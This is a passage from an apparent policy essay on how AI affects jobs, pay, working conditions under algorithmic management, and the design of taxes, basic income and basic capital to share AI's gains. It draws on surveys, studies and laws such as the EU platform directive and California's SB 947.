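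Both sets of findings can be true, because the experiments measured people who already had the job. Suppose a support centre has 100 agents and AI raises their output by 15 per cent. If customers ask no more questions than before, 87 agents can do the work. The employer can shrink the team without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave, and the remaining agents may be more equal in skill than ever. The 13 missing jobs would mostly have gone to newcomers. If cheaper support brought in many more customers, the centre might keep hiring, so demand for the product matters as much as the productivity gain. Marciniak makes the related point that a narrower gap in output does not show whether the employer will pay the weaker workers more.

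### How many firms use AI, and how many profit

AI has spread quickly since 2023. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the Census Bureau's current survey question. The earlier figure of 3.7 per cent came from a narrower question, so comparing the two overstates the increase since 2023. Workers are much more likely than firms to use AI, with close to half of American workers doing so in surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

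Large companies have gone further in adopting AI, though few have gained much from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These are managers' own assessments, and "any effect" includes very small ones.

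Workers can lose pay to AI even when their employer's profits stay flat. If a firm cuts $1 million in wages but spends $600,000 on AI and $400,000 on reorganising, its workers lose $1 million, its owners gain nothing and the AI supplier gains $600,000 in revenue. Competition may also lead firms to pass savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

### Larger firms and richer shareholders

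Babina and colleagues (2024) found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The gains went mainly to larger firms, and industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. The growth in employment counts against the simplest pessimistic argument, that firms will use AI to get by with fewer people. However, the data cover the years before generative AI, when firms mostly used AI for prediction. Firms that were about to grow anyway may also have been more willing to invest.

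The labour share is a more direct test of who gains. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini studied European regions from 2000 onwards, using patents to measure AI innovation. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a decline of 0.5 to 1.6 per cent in its labour share. From an average labour share of 52 per cent, that is a drop of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The effect is modest, and patents record where people invent AI rather than where employers use it.

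The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share of businesses outside farming at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release, so AI cannot be the main cause, though it could prolong it.

AI has raised shareholders' wealth far more visibly than it has lowered wages. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated in October 2025 that 30 companies linked to AI had added more than $5 trillion to American households' wealth in a year. If households own those shares in the same proportions as shares in general, the richest 1 per cent of households gained about $2.7 trillion, roughly $2 million each. The poorer half gained about $50 billion, less than $800 each. The Federal Reserve estimated that the richest 1 per cent held 31.7 per cent of all household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the most since its series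 began in 1989.

These gains are mostly unrealized, and they reflect the profits investors expect from AI rather than income that has already shifted away from workers. A crash in AI shares would hurt the rich most and reduce measured inequality. If investors are right, the new profits will go to people who were already wealthy, even if no one loses a job.

### What present data can reveal about full automation

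Nearly all the employment studies compare workers exposed to AI with workers it affects less. If AI weakened demand for every kind of work equally, the measured gap between the two groups would be zero. The gap overstates the loss of work when young people who would once have become programmers take less exposed jobs instead, because employment falls in one group and rises in the other. Under full automation, there would be no less exposed jobs for them to take and no comparison group for the studies to use.

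Steady wages don't rule out a later collapse either. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse. But wages would also look steady at first if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology that took decades to spread.

Early job losses can overstate AI's long-run damage to employment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. Past technologies created new occupations that nobody had predicted, and a few years of data on existing jobs would miss any that AI creates.

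The pessimists' claims about the transition can be tested against the data, though. If workers are losing their value, the hiring gap should spread to older workers, people who lose exposed jobs should struggle to find others, and pay should fall even where output grows. So far there are only faint signs of the first. In the main payroll sample, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 grew about 5 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Workers over 35 showed no clear gap.

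## Does AI in the hands of employers worsen working conditions?

AI can make a job worse without eliminating it. Algorithmic management is the use of software to direct and judge workers. Researchers have found the clearest harm from it among couriers and drivers who get work through apps. The evidence on ordinary employees is mixed, and some benefit.

### How AI shifts bargaining power

A worker's pay depends partly on what each side would do if they failed to agree. Suppose a translator's work is worth $40 an hour to an agency, and her best alternative job pays $20. If they split the difference, she earns $30. Then software becomes available that could do the same work for $35 an hour. The agency now has no reason to pay her more than $35, so splitting the difference gives her $27.50. The agency doesn't buy the software, because she is cheaper, but the threat of buying it has lowered her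 pay by $2.50 an hour.

Closer monitoring can also weaken workers' bargaining position. The economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that employers who cannot see how hard people work have to offer jobs that people are afraid to lose. Suppose a day's slacking is worth $10 to a worker, and the employer has a one-in-ten chance of noticing it and dismissing them. The job must then be worth at least $100 more to the worker than the next best option, or the worker gains by slacking. If software raises the chance to one in two, $20 is enough. The employer can therefore offer lower pay or a less pleasant job and still get the same effort.

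Software that matches staff to demand minute by minute can make workers bear the cost of quiet periods. A courier who earns €15 per hour of delivering but waits unpaid for 40 per cent of the shift averages €9 an hour. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that gig workers it interviewed around the world spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting unpaid for orders.

Employers can also use AI to capture what their best workers know. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support, an AI assistant learned partly from the chats of the company's most successful agents. Newcomers could then use methods that had taken others years to develop, which made the best agents easier to replace. But digital tools can strengthen workers' bargaining power too. *Job Quality and Digitalisation* notes that they can create more skilled and creative jobs, whose holders are harder to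 replace.

### What monitored workers report

In 2024 and 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed people of working age in all 27 EU countries. Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI* reports that 37 per cent of workers said their employers tracked their hours, and that algorithmic management affected about a quarter. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. The two surveys measure different things, since a manager can have a tool that affects only a few staff.

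Workers monitored or directed by software tend to have less autonomy and more intense work, but this depends heavily on where they live. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found the harm almost only in central and eastern Europe. In western Europe, job quality was generally no better or worse for these workers. The paper concludes that labour-market institutions, such as unions and employment law, protect western workers. That is plausible, but the two regions also differ in wealth and in the kinds of work people do, so the comparison can't show that institutions caused the difference.

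People who work online through platforms report much closer control. Eurofound, an EU research agency, surveyed 3,830 of them in 15 countries, most of them highly educated professionals such as software developers. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three quarters said the platform constantly tracked their time, two thirds said it monitored their communications and half said it watched their screens. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* places 43 per cent of them under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, game-like rewards, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance. Many skilled workers are therefore already under the kind of control that people usually associate with delivery apps.

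### Pace, injuries and pay

Human Rights Watch cites a March 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux. They worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Human Rights Watch also cites research by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average and about five in their first year.

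These figures show how bad the work is, but not how much of the harm comes from software. Couriers paid per delivery would have a reason to rush even if a human dispatcher assigned their orders. Evidence from Uber is more direct because it follows the same drivers before and after the company changed its algorithm. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) used data from 258 British drivers and about 1.5 million trips. It found that after Uber began setting pay separately for each trip, drivers earned less per hour and waited longer for work, while Uber kept a larger share of fares. Uber disputed the findings. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

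*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes how warehouses often use algorithms to set the pace of work and handheld devices to record whether each worker keeps up. In December 2024 a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also found that Amazon's researchers had linked speed to injuries. Amazon rejected the report and said it had later found that research flawed.

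Monitoring and AI tools also help some workers. Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* says case studies often find fewer physical dangers but more psychological strain. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* cites research in which some women gig workers felt safer because of the platform's surveillance. Marciniak reports that agents with the AI assistant in the customer-support study were less likely to quit, and that their conversations with customers improved. Workers can use the answers an assistant suggests, while a system that only times them mostly helps the employer.

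Long hours can also be partly a choice. Around 55,000 people in Estonia work through a platform each week, and about 70 per cent of them have another salaried job, according to ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026). Nearly 14,000 work at least 50 hours a week on platforms. Kaire Holts, who interviewed couriers and drivers there, found people who were overworked but believed they had a lot of autonomy.

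### A company that asked for twice the output

Software developers are far better paid than couriers, but their employers can also use AI to demand more from them. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (code changes the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

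| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Activity outside working hours | 7% | 11% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level among the 564 developers active for at least three months. But some of that rise might have happened without AI. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months, they linked AI use to an increase of 1.46 times. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase.

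The extra work fell on the people who review the code. The number of changes rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer doubled. People no longer looked at every change, so each reviewer probably examined only about 1.6 times as many as before, on a rough calculation. Reviewers coped mostly by approving roughly twice as many changes without comment, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Changes written with AI also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

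He and colleagues did not find a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, but that measure can miss faults that surface later. The study leaves out job satisfaction, mentoring, meetings and design work. It has no data on pay, so it cannot show whether developers shared in the gain. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month. The results may not apply elsewhere, because the company was unusually favourable to AI, set no limits on its use, and let developers choose when to start using it.

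Other research suggests that the problem is wider. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review tends to fall as signs of AI automation increase. Most code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported having more changes to check and a problem with careless AI-written changes from newcomers. Using AI for the reviews has not clearly helped. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up than those who did not.

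### The people who train and moderate AI

AI companies also depend on people who label data, rate answers and read disturbing material so that software can learn to recognise it. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour. Sama said the fee also covered its other costs and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

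Content moderators do similar work for social networks. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. They were suing Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, so the figure does not measure how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Meta did not comment on the case but said it required contractors to provide counselling and good pay.

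Better-paid raters can also have little job security. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. They had evaluated and improved Google's AI. Internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. AI companies that buy this work through contractors can benefit from low pay without being the workers' legal employer.

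### Unions and works councils

The Writers Guild of America won some of the best-known limits on AI at work after a 148-day strike in 2023. Its contract barred Hollywood studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and made them tell writers when material came from AI. It did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts. The writers could win these terms because their strike stopped production. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would cost the studios far less. Unions may therefore do best to secure such terms while employers still need their members.

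In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a legal right to a say in technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 the employer has had to pay for an expert when the council needs to assess AI. But in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a works council could not stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. The better results in western Europe are consistent with such rights helping, but they do not isolate the effect of works councils.

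### The EU directive on platform work

Governments have also passed laws that do not depend on workers' ability to strike. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work required member states to put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Where a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that for existing contracts this presumption applies only from that deadline.

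Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor them and make decisions. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for an explanation and a review, according to Punto Informatico's *Gig economy* (2026). Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state, read their private conversations or try to predict whether they will join a union.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to write the EU Platform Workers Directive into national law, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers"). It is too early to know how the directive will change working conditions, and passing a law on time does not guarantee much improvement. Estonia chose a minimal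 version, and the ride-hailing company Bolt said in July that its drivers would remain independent contractors, as the Estonian newspaper Delovye Vedomosti reported. Poland's draft law goes further than the directive requires and would let the labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

Spain has had a similar presumption of employment for couriers since 2021. Deliveroo left the country that year. Glovo kept using self-employed couriers and announced only in December 2024, after heavy fines, that it would employ them. This suggests that such laws can change a company's behaviour, but only with years of enforcement. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers as self-employed. Even perfect enforcement would therefore leave most platform workers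 without an employee's right to sick pay or a minimum wage.

### California's limits on automated dismissal

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will forbid employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person check the result, tell the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. If the check does not support the result, the employer may not act on it. The penalty is $500 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, so nobody can measure its impact yet.

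The law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the result (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because a scanner recorded too few parcels, a manager could confirm the total in the scanner records and approve the dismissal, even if the scanner had been faulty all week. The law works much better if the manager also asks the worker or checks other records, which it allows but does not require. The software company's silent approvals show how easily human review can become a formality when reviewers have too much to check.

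The law also leaves out many workers and decisions. It covers only employees, because legislators removed protection for gig workers, and it does not govern how software sets pay or schedules. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that it does not define "primarily relies" or give workers their own right to sue, although they may be able to use another state law. Unions can waive the rules if their contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management. From January 2027, a separate law, AB 1883, will ban the use of AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions, though lawyers are still trying to interpret its safety exception, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

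### Is private ownership the cause?

Private employers gain directly from cutting labour costs, but public employers also misuse software. Houston's public school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers on their pupils' test results, and considered the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers sue because they had no way to check their scores. The district then agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Britain's state-owned Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches because faulty accounting software, which was not AI, showed money missing.

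Public ownership still gave the Houston teachers an advantage. The US Constitution requires government employers to follow a fair procedure before they take away a protected job, whereas most private employers in the country can dismiss people without giving a reason. California's new law covers both public and private employers. Private ownership alone also probably doesn't explain the difference between eastern and western Europe, since most people in both regions work for private employers.

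Worker-owned companies offer a more direct test, because the same people would gain from harsher monitoring and endure it. In the 1980s the political scientist Edward Greenberg found that worker-owned plywood mills in the American north-west used far fewer supervisors than conventional mills, because members had a stake in the result and watched one another. That evidence predates algorithmic management. In a 2006 study of Italian firms, John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that worker-owned companies paid about 14 per cent less than conventional ones but kept employment steadier. Workers who own their company can choose gentler management, but they are still under pressure to compete with companies that manage more harshly.

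## Could taxes and cash payments share the gains?

A government could leave AI in private hands, tax the income it generates and pay the money out to everyone. This works only if the government can tax that income, and automation changes who receives it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey proposed taxes and payments and ask how each would fare as AI takes over more work. They conclude that after full automation, a policy can't reduce inequality much unless it reaches the income from machines and compute.

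### Why income moves to hardware

In their model, production needs physical capital, such as buildings, chips and robots, and it needs thinking to direct that capital. People or AI software can do the thinking. Most of the income goes to the owners of whatever is scarce, which changes across three stages.

- **AI as a tool:** People do the work with AI's help. Software becomes plentiful while human thought stays scarce, so workers and the owners of physical capital end up with nearly all the income.
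- **Partial automation:** AI does some essential tasks alone and people move to the others. Output rises much more and inequality stays high for longer, but human work is scarce again in the end and keeps a stable share of income.
- **Full automation:** Software can do all the thinking, and its owners can copy it onto any suitable machine. Only hardware is scarce, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent.

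Suppose hardware earns a third of all income and the elasticity of substitution between hardware and thinking is 0.5. If AI makes thinking ten times as plentiful while the amount of hardware stays fixed, hardware's share of income rises to 83 per cent, and if thinking becomes 100 times as plentiful, it rises to 98 per cent.

Growiec and colleagues rate a tax on AI software, such as a token tax, as the least effective in the long run, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero in their model. But the model leaves out market power, and a developer with few rivals could keep charging high prices. The price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so a token tax is partly a tax on hardware. A more serious weakness is that a company that uses its own model to run its own businesses would not pay the tax, because it sells no tokens.

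### The cost of a basic income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Andrew Yang made $1,000 a month for every American adult the centre of his 2020 presidential campaign, and in *Tax the Bots* he now wants to fund such payments by taxing AI instead of labour. Paying all 342 million Americans $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion. That is 78 per cent of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year, and the rest would have to cover pensions, healthcare, defence and all other spending. Paying only the 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion, or 62 per cent of revenue.

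These figures overstate the burden on taxpayers as a group. A couple that pays $24,000 more in tax and receives $24,000 in payments loses nothing. But the government still has to collect the money, and higher tax rates change how much people work and invest.

Tax revenue from ordinary economic growth would not cover the cost of the payment. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers a case in which AI speeds up American productivity growth by half a percentage point a year. After 30 years the economy is 16 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, but federal revenue as a share of output is only 0.14 percentage points higher. At today's scale, the larger economy and the higher share would together bring in nearly $900 billion more a year, about a fifth of the cost.

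Federal debt would also be lower by 39 per cent of output in this case. But Dynan and colleagues warn that most of the improvement comes from assuming that benefits and public services fall behind other people's incomes, which voters may not accept. Even in their harshest case, only 6 per cent of workers lose their jobs permanently. The payment would cost about 14 per cent of today's output, but only 1.4 per cent if much faster growth made the economy ten times as large.

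### What could governments tax?

The table compares the main options. The yields are rough calculations that ignore any change in behaviour, and they are for the United States unless noted.

| Tax | Who pays it first | Example of yearly yield | Main ways to avoid it | Effect on inequality after full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Owners of large fortunes | 2% on the richest 1% of households: $1.1 trillion | Understate values, move assets or residence abroad | Strong |
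| Capital income | Owners of shares, machines and property | An extra 10%: $1.2 trillion | Invest abroad, save less | Strong |
| Compute and robots | Owners of data centres and robots | 10% on Nvidia's worldwide sales: $46 billion | Build in another country | Strong |
| Tokens | Buyers or sellers of AI services | 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026: $1 billion | Run a model privately | Fades |
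| Land and natural resources | Landowners | All the rent: $1.5 trillion | Very hard to avoid | Weaker |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends | 10%: $2.1 trillion | Save, or spend abroad | Weaker |

Governments could start by removing the tax advantage that income from capital has over wages. Milanovic points out in Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) that Americans with incomes above $400,000 pay 35 per cent on an extra dollar of wages but 15 per cent on an extra dollar from capital. Those with incomes below $100,000 pay 24 per cent on wages and 15 per cent on income from capital.

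Taxes on specific machines are harder to design. A robot tax needs a legal line between a robot and an ordinary machine, and factories could redesign their equipment so that it doesn't count as a robot. A tax on AI chips has a clearer target, and an energy tax is even easier to collect because meters already record how much electricity a data centre uses. But an owner who can build the next data centre abroad can avoid all three taxes.

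Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for countries to cap how many robots and chips companies may build. Governments would auction tradable permits to build within the cap and pay the proceeds to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Because companies would pay before they build, they would have less chance to hide the income later. The plan requires the main AI powers to agree on a cap and inspect one another's industry, which is much harder than passing a tax.

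Owners cannot move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But a land tax would raise too little, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income. Taking the whole rent would raise about $4,400 per American, a little over a third of the $12,000 payment. Trammell and Patel point out that if the tax took more than the whole rent, owners would want to give their land away. To tax only the land, officials would also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

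A consumption tax with a constant rate does not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction of a dollar's purchases whether a person spends it now or in ten years. Poorer people spend a larger share of their income and so pay a larger share of it in tax, but equal payments can more than make up for this. Suppose a government charges 20 per cent and returns the proceeds equally, giving each household $20,000. A household that spends $40,000 pays $8,000 and gains $12,000 overall, while one that spends $1 million pays $200,000 and loses $180,000.

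That tax would barely reduce a billionaire's power. If the household spending $1 million owns $1 billion, it pays 0.02 per cent of its wealth in tax and can reinvest almost everything else. A consumption tax therefore spreads income much better than it spreads control. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, consider it the best main tax during the transition. They expect it to fail later if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI.

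### Bridgewater's token tax

Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has proposed a 35 per cent tax on AI use. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* reports that the fund expects the tax to raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens. Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's chief investment officer, prefers shares to cash because politicians would have less say over when and how people benefit.

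The reported estimate of $600 billion could be a yearly amount or a total. If it is yearly, customers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion a year on AI, and each American would get shares worth about $1,750 a year. If it is a total over four years, the shares would be worth about $440 a year. Large purchases of AI shares would also push up their price, so some of the benefit would go to existing shareholders.

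Bridgewater also argues that the tax system should not favour AI over workers, whose wages are subject to payroll tax. A token tax would make AI more expensive, so employers would be willing to pay a person more for the same task. If software does an hour of a clerk's work for $20 and the seller passes on the whole tax, the price rises to $27. But if the cost of AI halves every year, the price falls back to $20 in about five months. The tax is therefore better at raising money than at protecting wages.

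*Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) reports that critics doubt governments can meter AI use and see the plan's share purchases as further public support for the industry. Bridgewater acknowledges that it would have to pay the taxes it recommends, but as an investor in AI it could also gain if people accepted the technology more readily. The plan would spread some ownership, though probably little control. At Anthropic's $1.1 trillion valuation at its public offering, even $600 billion would buy only about half of that one leading company.

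### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 for a progressive tax, either on everyone or on the exceptional profits he expects AI companies to earn. Fortune (2026) reported that he warned billionaires that if they oppose a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Yang says Amodei has also proposed a token tax of 3 per cent of revenue.

In June, Amodei set out a broader programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential* but gave no tax rates. He wants governments to track job losses better and to slow them with retention incentives for employers and wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who have to take a worse-paid job. If AI permanently lowers demand for labour, he thinks a basic income may be necessary, financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also suggests investment accounts for everyone.

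Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the essay that links each policy to the unemployment rate.

- At about 5 per cent unemployment, the government would extend the investment accounts it now offers children to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, and could put shares in AI companies into them. It would also offer wage insurance.
- At about 10 per cent, unemployment insurance would last longer automatically, and people who had used it up would receive monthly payments. Anthropic would also support rules that make all firms slow the pace at which they replace workers.
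- At unprecedented levels, the government would need new taxes and lasting income support. The sources of money that Gizmodo quotes from the framework include capital gains, consumption and the tokens, compute or revenue of AI companies.

The proposals are most detailed for the least severe cases. In its summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic concedes that it is less certain about the right answers for the worst case, the one that matters most to people who fear private ownership of superintelligence. The evidence for the early measures is mixed. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but reports less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

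The unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger too, because it falls when people stop looking for work. If 10 people in a workforce of 100 lose their jobs, unemployment is 10 per cent. If six of them then stop looking, it falls to about 4 per cent although nobody has found a job. Anthropic therefore wants governments to watch labour force participation, wages and labour's share of income as well.

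Investment accounts help only if they start early. A $1,000 deposit earning 7 per cent a year grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, enough to replace a few weeks' wages. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon.

### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think that after full automation, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They prefer it to taxing capital income or spending because they want to keep ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, widely spread. A progressive spending tax could also be avoided by rich people who expect a future government to lower it, since they can wait and spend then.

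They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add public money to small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer, not set aside for their heirs. Taxing it should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing living people's wealth would.

Owners can avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere, and full automation would make this much faster. Suppose an investor owns $100 million of machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If the machines earn 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If they earn 100 per cent, this takes about seven months. Capital moves even faster if the machines wear out or become obsolete quickly. Chips that lose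 30 per cent of their value each year are worth about a third of their original price after three years, so an owner can soon leave a country by not replacing them.

Today, investors also need to put their factories near suitable workers. Robots could run a factory almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space, where no country collects taxes.

Governments have had some success against tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 per cent tax on American payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because tax havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel fear that in an automated world, the country with the lowest taxes could attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others combined, and punishing it would hurt them too much. They have only a faint hope that AI would help countries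 monitor one another and keep their promises. Competition of this kind would therefore strengthen the case for a global tax while making it harder for countries to agree on one.

### Who would bear the tax?

Albrecht argues that savers can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. If they insist on earning 4 per cent after tax, a 20 per cent tax means each investment must earn 5 per cent before tax. Investors then stop paying for machines that earn less. Workers have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and employers pay them less.

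Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $66.70 and owners $33.30, and the elasticity of substitution is 1. With the 20 per cent tax, firms eventually use about 28 per cent fewer machines. Output falls to $89.40 and wages to $59.60, while the tax raises $6. Workers lose $7.10, so they are worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more firms cut back on machines in response to a tax. The conditions that would make owners rich would therefore also make taxing them more costly.

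This is a strong objection to heavy capital taxes while most people still live on wages, but the loss depends on savers refusing any lower return, and many rich people would probably keep saving. The objection also does not apply to rent. If Nvidia's shareholders would build the same chips for half the profit, taxing the other half would not reduce the number of chips. But officials may struggle to tell rent from an ordinary return, particularly in an industry where most start-ups fail.

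The objection also changes after full automation, when there are few wages left to lose and the harm from the tax is slower growth. Suppose machines earn 20 per cent a year and their owners reinvest nine tenths of it, so that the economy grows by 18 per cent. If the government takes a quarter of the return and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to 13.5 per cent. After 20 years the economy is about 13 times its original size instead of 27 times. People without capital are still much better off than without the payments, but a lower tax may eventually serve them better. With a 10 per cent tax the economy grows by 16.2 per cent, and after about 39 years the annual payments are larger than under the 25 per cent tax.

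### Cash or capital?

Universal basic capital gives everyone a holding of income-earning assets instead of a regular payment. Few people have one now. Milanovic calculates in Social Europe that 77 per cent of households across advanced and middle-income countries receive less than about $100 per person a year from capital. In the United States, the share is almost 60 per cent.

A tax-funded basic income and public ownership of shares can provide the same income. Once 90 per cent of income goes to capital, a tax of about 15 per cent on that income would pay for a basic income worth 14 per cent of output. Giving the public 15 per cent of all capital would provide as much. Income from shares would grow with the economy, but a payment fixed at $12,000 would shrink from 14 per cent of output per person to 0.5 per cent after 20 years of 18 per cent annual growth unless lawmakers kept raising it.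 Owners would have a reason to lobby against each rise.

Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital partly for this reason and partly because it is the only policy in their survey that directly changes who owns things. They insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate the holdings, because ownership would otherwise soon concentrate again. But someone who needed $20,000 for an operation could not sell shares to pay for it, so people would also need insurance or cash. The holdings would also have to include companies that do not exist yet, because today's companies could become a small part of the economy. One proposal is to require all large firms to give some of their shares to a public fund.

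Cash reaches people immediately, which is its main advantage while jobs are disappearing. It spreads income but leaves control with the existing owners. Basic capital could spread control too, but only if the public can vote the shares or choose who votes them.

Researchers have tested giving people cash much more than giving them capital. In the largest recent American trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Sam Altman was among the donors. In 2024 Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that people who got $1,000 a month earned about $1,500 a year less from other sources than the comparison group. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week, mostly to have more leisure, and did not find better jobs. Including the payments, their income was still about $10,000 a year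 higher than the comparison group's.

A larger trial in Kenya, by the charity GiveDirectly, covers about 23,000 people in 195 villages and will pay some of them for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found after two years that recipients had not worked less overall, though many had left paid jobs to work for themselves.

These trials are good evidence that modest payments do not make most people stop working. That matters during the transition but hardly at all after full automation, when the economy would not need their work. The trials cannot show what it would take to fund a national scheme, because the money came from donors rather than new taxes. No country has adopted a permanent universal basic income.

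### Countries without AI companies

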